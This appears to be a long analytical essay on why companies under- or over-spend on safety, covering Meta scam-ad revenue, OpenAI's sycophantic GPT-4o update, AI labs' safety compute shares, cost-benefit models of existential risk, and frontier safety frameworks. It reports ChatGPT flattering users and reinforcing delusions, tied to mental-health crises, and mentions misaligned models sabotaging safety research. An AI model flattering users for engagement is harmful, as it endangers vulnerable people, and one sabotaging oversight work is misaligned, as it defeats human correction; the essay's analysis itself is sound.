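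The targets partly support Stone's account of the 0.15%. A fall from 10.1% to 7.3% of revenue would be worth roughly $5 billion a year, far more than the limit allowed. Either the limit applied to only part of Meta's work against scams, or Meta expected to sell most of the freed advertising space to other advertisers. Stone's denial that Meta acted only under compulsion is harder to accept, because it contradicts the strategy document and because Meta verified all advertisers only where the law required it. Still, Meta set targets for reducing scam revenue and removed 134 million scam advertisements in 2025, so it did not keep every profitable scam.

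### OpenAI and the flattering chatbot

The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from interviews. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval, for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It tested several versions on users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

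OpenAI released HH, a version of ChatGPT, on 25 April and decided two days later to withdraw it because users were complaining about its flattery. The company went back to the March version, which had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the last two updates had both been too sycophantic. Users who believed what ChatGPT told them did not have the same reason to complain as those who noticed the flattery and disliked it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

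These accounts support the claim that usage figures outweighed the tone team's objection. They do not show a calculation like Meta's, because OpenAI could put a number on the benefit of releasing HH but not on the harm. It had measured how often users returned, but it had no test in place for sycophancy (Anthropic had developed one in 2022) and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

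It is less clear how much OpenAI's managers knew about the danger to vulnerable people. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, tested an earlier model in about 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about suicide and eating disorders. She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account shows that the company had been warned, but not that the people who approved HH five years later had the warning in mind. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

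OpenAI said it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and tracked return visits because they showed that ChatGPT was useful. In August it switched the default model to GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions more. The company also began to search for discussions of suicide, encourage breaks and alert parents if their children planned to harm themselves. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

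Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's messages. His announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could now choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

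The timing suggests that competition influenced the decision to relax, but Altman said the reason was that the risk had fallen. OpenAI had also accepted that GPT-5 would be somewhat less appealing when it released the model. It may have done so to protect itself as well as vulnerable users, since it already faced bad publicity over ChatGPT's effect on them.

### Which documents become public

Leaks and lawsuits mostly reveal bad decisions, because employees seldom leak a memo they approve of and nobody sues over an accident that a company prevented. Suppose a company takes the careful option in 90 decisions out of 100, and outsiders see the papers behind 1% of the careful decisions and 20% of the careless ones. On average, they will see about one careful decision for every two careless ones. Reuters reported some documents that reflect well on Meta, including managers' congratulations to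 staff who had reduced scams. But the documents are much better evidence of how a company can reason than of how often companies reason that way.

A calculation that becomes public can also make a company look worse than a rival that never made one. In 1973, the engineer Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to General Motors. Decades later, lawyers for burn victims used his memo against the company and argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Juries reacted badly to such calculations, as the experiments with mock jurors would suggest.

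By 2014, General Motors was telling staff to keep certain words out of their reports, including "deathtrap" and "powder keg" but also ordinary words such as "defect", "serious" and "safety". Viscusi suspects that fear of the courts was also behind this instruction, though he acknowledges that nobody has shown this.

The remaining record can be one-sided, as it is for General Motors' faulty ignition switches. The company estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, and did not begin one until 2014. It has published no estimate of the lives a recall would have saved. Viscusi made his own estimate by multiplying the 13 deaths the company had acknowledged by $9.1 million, the government's value for a life. The total of $118 million was enough to justify the recall even without counting injuries, although he made the calculation already knowing how many people had died.

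## What AI developers spend on safety and what would be worth spending

AI developers have published only a few figures on their safety spending, mostly as shares of their computing power, or compute. Economists have estimated how much would be worth spending if everyone's losses counted, not just the developers' own.

### The published figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most recent figure. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to an EconoTimes news report on the analysis, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

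A figure for one week depends heavily on what else was running. Suppose a large training run took half of that week's research compute. After the run ended, the same safety work would make up 12% of the remaining compute use, double its earlier share. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, and expects its own figure to change if developers agreed to slow down together. This expectation fits the race models, in which each developer spends less on safety because of its rivals.

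*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. Because the pledge was for a fixed amount, its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year and it had reserved a fifth of the 2023 level throughout, safety would have received less than 4% of the four-year total. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the safety team, Fortune reported that the company had not kept the pledge and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute.

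Published research gives a rougher measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort titles into safety, capabilities and other work. The sample, described in *safety blogs*, contained 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of Anthropic's output fell steadily. The study suggests that Anthropic may do as much safety research as before but publish more about its products. Counting titles also gives a week-long project the same weight as a year-long one.

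### Why a spending share is hard to read

Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, so the 6% could include much that Anthropic would have funded anyway. It could also include research that no customer would pay for.

The share spent on safety also depends on what the company counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting any research that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In their hypothetical example of a company's accounts, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute. Automated checks for misuse by customers take another 4% of all compute, so counting them as safety would double the safety share to 8%.

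In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary between capabilities research and other work too fuzzy to classify everything correctly. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than let a company relabel capabilities research as something else. This makes sense for a rule meant to slow AI down, but using the same definition to measure safety spending would make that spending look smaller than it is.

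Other safety costs do not appear in a research budget. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), and a company could record that as an operating expense. Postponing a release reduces sales but may require no extra spending. A developer could therefore spend 2% of its compute on safety and hold back a lucrative model for months, while a rival spent 10% and released its models without delay.

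A company can also give up some of its product's abilities. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The Next Web reported the figures in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering the data may have been cheap, but Moonshot also loses any business from customers who wanted those skills. The benefit is limited, since the model still scores far above the previous model's 33%.

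Audited accounts would make the shares easier to compare. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how much compute they use for capabilities research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead them. That may be accurate enough to tell whether a company has halved its capabilities research. But if the error is 6 percentage points of all compute, it could be larger than the whole safety budget.

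### The losses in Anthropic's prospectus

A company selling shares to the American public must tell investors the risks they face. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, is therefore evidence of which losses a developer thinks it may have to bear. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages concern threats to the business.

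Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models might act harmfully without human intervention, and people might use them to write malicious software or attack infrastructure. The models also do a growing share of the company's safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover the damage from a catastrophe. If so, the company is judgment-proof against the worst harms it describes, because it could not pay for them in full.

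In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic counts harms from AI only as possible costs to its shareholders. The filing even treats the company's public warnings as a possible cost, because plaintiffs might use them against it in court. He argues that the prospectus leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else, and whether shareholders might eventually have to pay for that too. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement", partly because it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct against those of its shareholders.

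A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic ignores harm to others. Listing risks also helps protect a company if shareholders later sue. Chakravorti's objection goes a little too far, because Anthropic does say, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that would "harm society". Saeri and colleagues found that almost no large company mentioned that risk in its public documents. But Chakravorti finds no estimate of the damage or of who would suffer it.

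His examples of neglected victims are a person whom a Dutch algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing material. He took them from a register of 103 AI risks he created with the charity Oxfam. They show how AI can harm outsiders, but he doesn't connect any of them to Anthropic's products. It would be hard to say how much of such harm belongs in one company's accounts.

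Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety. The foreword describes benefits to outsiders, such as the discovery of more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Chakravorti complains that the company's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort instead of results. Finding the flaws is a result, but its value depends on how many were fixed before attackers found them.

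### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American government agencies typically place on saving a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). He compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response, mostly through reduced economic activity.

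In his model, everyone faces a single moment of danger ten years from now, with a 1% chance of extinction if society does nothing. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further sum of that size would remove half of what was left. If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

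0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*)

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when he alters one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
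| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Society also values a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

As in the Gordon-Loeb example, the best budget can be smaller when safety work is more effective, because society can remove most of the avoidable risk with less spending. In 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the best share to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or hard to reduce.

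These percentages are too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This happens because the model in his March 2025 draft includes the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year.

Counting all ten years' costs changes the result a great deal. With Jones's other inputs unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero unless the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Very large spending is therefore still defensible for someone who accepts those estimates, but at the 1% risk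 that Jones calls conservative, the best amount is zero.

How well the spending would work is also an assumption. Nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the risk of extinction, and if funding rose suddenly, there might be too few capable researchers to hire. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, more than four times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. No developer could pay for a programme of that size on its own, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

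In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They calculate how much of its consumption society should be willing to give up every year, forever, to have AI that is certain to bring abundance instead of AI that might destroy humanity. Even at very low estimates of the risk, such as AI researcher Yann LeCun's, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10%. In their baseline case, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, so extinction would destroy a very rich future.

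Their figure of 10% of consumption is the most society should be willing to pay to eliminate the risk, not a recommended budget. If the money removed only half of the risk, society should be willing to pay less. They call current underinvestment "colossal" and cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. But a share of publications and a share of consumption measure different things, and neither measures how much an extra dollar of research would achieve.

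### How much compute a developer should move

Gan considers how a single developer should divide its compute among safety research, serving customers and research that makes its models more capable. As in his model of competing labs, a developer at full speed reaches the most capable systems in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At that speed, it uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A regulator changes this division to lower the risk as far as possible while limiting how much customers lose.

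In the model, danger builds up with every month that a capable system is in use and with every gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger, by about 8% for each month of research at the 5% share. Half of this learning comes from studying the models the developer has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

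The table shows what happens if customers provide all the extra compute and give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

| Rule | Safety's share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Gradual decrease | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

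Spending early on safety helps because the knowledge gained protects everything that follows. It is also cheaper, since the developer has less compute then and its AI is less useful to customers. In the model, capability covers the second half of its range in about the last three months, and those months account for three-quarters of the danger. A developer that waited for the danger to appear would therefore have little time left to learn.

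The gradual rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51%, depending on what the chance would be at full speed. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard *H*, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The rule cuts *H* by almost half in both cases, so the second drop is larger only because the starting probability is higher. Gan treats that starting probability as a judgment, not an estimate.

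The effect of the rule depends mainly on how productive safety research is. Gan set its productivity to match a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research were only a tenth as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, Gan's formulas imply that the gradual rule would lower the risk only to about 73%.

The results also depend on how customers value the services they lose. Gan assumes that the first compute taken from them is the least valuable. If every unit were equally valuable, the same loss to customers would allow less safety research, and a constant rule would leave a 64.7% chance of catastrophe instead of 57.7%. He also assumes that the danger ends once the developer has built the most capable systems.

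Even a much larger sacrifice leaves considerable risk. If customers give up 69.1% of the value of their services, the best rule he tested that doesn't cut capabilities research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 30%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it to 21%, but makes customers wait longer for better models.

Whether a developer should take compute for safety from customers or from capabilities research depends partly on how much each uses. Taking a little compute from a very large research programme delays it only slightly. Gan finds that, for a modest safety budget, capabilities research is the cheaper source if it uses more than about 64% of all compute. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for paying customers. If all of that went to capabilities research, research would be the cheaper source,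 but the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute. Converted to the same measure, Gan's figures are about 9% for his full-speed developer and about 23% under the constant rule. If Anthropic defines safety work roughly as Gan does, its share for the week in July was below even his full-speed case. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

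Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work. In versions where safety research did not also speed up capabilities, a regulator could set a constant rule in advance and do almost as well as one that knew which version was true. In versions where it sped up capabilities, that rule could leave the chance of catastrophe about six percentage points higher than necessary, because the regulator had misjudged what safety research would cost.

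The developer in this model has no interests of its own, but a rough calculation shows when self-interest alone would justify the gradual rule. Suppose a company earns $67 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter pace, and loses revenue in proportion to the services its customers lose. The rule would cost it about $11.6 billion over 18 months. If the company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would wipe it out, the rule would save its owners an expected $110 billion by cutting the risk from 25% to 14%. The owners would therefore gain from adopting it even if they had no concern for outsiders.

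If the owners think the initial risk is only 1%, the same rule saves them about $5 billion, which is less than it costs them. It would still be worth more than $16 trillion to 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life. The owners break even at an initial risk of about 2.4%, so this much safety spending goes beyond self-interest only if they believe the risk is lower than that.

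## What frontier safety frameworks promise

A developer whose owners think a catastrophe is unlikely has little financial reason to pay for expensive safeguards, but it might pay for them anyway if it had promised to. Most promises in frontier safety frameworks are conditional. If a model is dangerously capable, the company promises not to release it, or in some cases not to continue developing it, without certain protections.

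Under a rule like this, the decision to add a safeguard doesn't depend on its price. A company that had promised to put the earlier fraud filter on any model capable of large-scale fraud would only need to test the model to decide whether to add the filter. If the model proved capable, the company would pay $2 million for the filter, even though the filter would save it only $0.6 million.

The company also makes the promise before it knows what keeping it will cost. When Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, it had far fewer customers to lose by delaying a model. By the earlier estimate, a week's delay could now cost it about $130 million in sales. A company can easily make generous promises about a distant threshold, but it has a strong reason to reinterpret or rewrite them once keeping them becomes expensive.

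### Thresholds, safeguards and decision-makers

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
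|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that trigger safeguards | Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons; replacing scarce experts in making new ones; sabotage by widely trusted AI systems; automating AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
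| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security against weapons misuse; monitoring and risk reports for sabotage; security research, logging and outside review for automated research | High: enough protection before release to make severe harm unlikely. Critical: protection during development too | A documented case, before release, that the risk is acceptable; recommended levels of security against theft |
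| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined in some cases by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leaders, through the same process | Google |
| What follows a breach | Investigation, correction, reports to the board and possibly a public notice | Investigation and correction | No stated penalty |

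OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model rated High could make existing routes to such harm easier, and one rated Critical could open new routes. OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's protections, which include isolated test environments, monitoring of models that staff use, and blocks on customer misuse.

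None of the three companies promises to pay anybody if it breaks its own rules, so any real consequence of a breach has to come from outside the frameworks. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

### Where cost comes back in

Since version 3 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally",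 and its own plan is less demanding. It promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for slowing down through joint action by developers and government measures that change their incentives. The race models support this argument, but the argument also excuses each company from making the promises that would cost it most.

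Anthropic sets further targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One target was to build a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as well as outside testers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the system in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Such work can protect outsiders, but a company that sets only goals it considers achievable will rarely commit to a ruinous expense.

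Anthropic does promise to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
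- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

Anthropic does not promise to wait when a rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, which is when waiting would probably lose it the most business. Its promise to wait while in the lead may only reflect self-interest, since a selfish leader in Armstrong et al.'s race model also gives up its lead for safety. Its promise to match careful rivals could provide the assurance that firms lack in Kunreuther and Heal's model. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to suspend the promise.

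Under another clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost". Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

OpenAI's competitor clause allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

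These clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. Suppose fraudsters can use any of five equally capable models, and filters on all five would prevent $500 million of losses a year. A filter on only one might prevent almost nothing, because the fraudsters would switch to another model. Each company could truthfully say that its missing filter made little difference, and all five would go without filters. Anthropic has made this argument harder to use. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision, and the company must describe its efforts to get governments to act.

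Anthropic's risk reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers for the world at large. Unlike a ROSI calculation, this assessment includes outsiders' losses. But when marginal risk matters to the decision, the benefits can include Anthropic's own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Revenue helps pay for both, so Anthropic's lost business can count as a loss to the world.

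Somebody must also decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but called the assessments needed to rule this out "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. OpenAI also acted before it was certain. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Another company with equally uncertain results could have waited for proof.

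Companies must also judge whether a safeguard is adequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the text "isn't much of a commitment". A company under pressure to release a model could accept weaker evidence without formally breaking its rule.

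### How the promises have changed

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models from low to critical risk and said it would release only those rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In the 2025 version, it dropped the two lowest ratings and based release on whether safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It also stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025), arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical rating had covered a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

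OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the text dates from December 2023 and that the company considers it a poor fit for the systems it now builds.

Anthropic's central public promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3 of the policy replaced that promise with the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic described the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy as massive.

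In a footnote to the older promise, however, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger and urge the American government to act. Version 3 made this dependence on rivals' safeguards a main principle of the policy.

Smaller revisions can also make a promise cheaper to keep. In 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic justified the narrower list by saying that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get round its filters than to steal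 the model.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research, which determines when its promises to delay apply. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also crosses it, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

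In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the test of pace would not be met if AI dramatically sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. This is a defensible way to identify runaway improvement, but it would allow a developer to come to rely heavily on automated research without having to delay anything.

A company that could never revise its framework would be bound by guesses it made in 2023. But the right to revise also lets managers reconsider a promise after they learn how much it would cost to keep. They can also become more cautious. Anthropic states that it may pause even when its policy does not require it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

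### Public benefit status and the Trust

The people who control a company might hold it to an expensive promise even if its framework's text can't. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance outsiders' interests against its stockholders'. According to Anthropic's prospectus, it must also consider its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore defend the fraud filter by pointing to the victims it would save, without showing that stockholders would gain.

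Delaware law requires directors to balance these interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should have. It also lets only stockholders sue to enforce that duty, so the victims of a fraud could not. Public benefit status gives directors more freedom to protect outsiders but does little to require it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make them more likely to use that freedom. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. They hold special shares that carry no right to profits but let them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the number of directors they could elect was to grow over time. The trustees can now generally choose and remove a majority of the board.

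Under the prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders also gets a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. That share carries no right to profits either. Only one of Anthropic's five classes of stock was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

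Ordinary investors therefore cannot outvote the founders to make the company abandon a costly safeguard. But the founders' votes also limit the Trust's independence. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Before the share offering, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, though the terms were unclear.

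Under the safety policy, the Trust has a veto in only a few cases. Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, usually decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer whether the company has assessed a risk adequately. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but does not need its consent. The trustees could still replace a majority of the directors if they disagreed, so their influence depends partly on whether they would be willing to do that over a single safety decision.

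### The Race to the Top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can gain a competitive advantage by keeping its safety promises. In this "Race to the Top", as he calls it, responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers, and rivals adopt them to avoid falling behind. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

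If he is right, safety becomes more profitable for the company. Suppose the fraud filter also attracted staff and customers worth $2 million a year. The company's total benefit would rise from $0.6 million to $2.6 million, and its ROSI from −70% to +30%. It would then buy the filter for the return. This could protect a great many people, but the company would still have no commercial reason to buy a safeguard that cost more than it brought in.

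The Race to the Top also favours safeguards that outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a published risk report, but may never hear that a company spent an extra month looking for hidden faults in a model. Once every developer has adopted a practice, it no longer distinguishes any of them, although the first company to drop it might lose staff.

Amodei cites his own experience of recruitment but gives no figures, and he has an interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence. The idea is plausible, since many consumers in the Swiss market experiments paid extra to protect a bystander. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so rivalry was not the only reason. Companies can also imitate each other's exceptions,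 and all three frameworks have made some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

Amodei concedes that a company can raise its rivals' safety standards most effectively when it leads the field, and that leading also speeds up AI development. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If the company did not expect to earn the money back, those sacrifices would be better evidence that it looks beyond financial returns than a profitable reputation is.

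Amodei's own proposals suggest that the Race to the Top is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that developers must slow down. By November, he was proposing legislation that included limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing a policy on the pace of development. Developers would need a legal limit less if staff and customers already rewarded enough caution.

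The Race to the Top also spreads only safety methods that already exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Rivals could copy all of Anthropic's practices and still be unsafe if those practices don't work on much more capable models.

### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

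California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York's RAISE Act soon will too. A developer can now be penalized for breaking a promise it could once have dropped quietly, even if its staff and customers don't care.

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what they promise in their frameworks. They can also change a framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects the state to enforce its promises has a reason to make fewer of them or to word them more vaguely.

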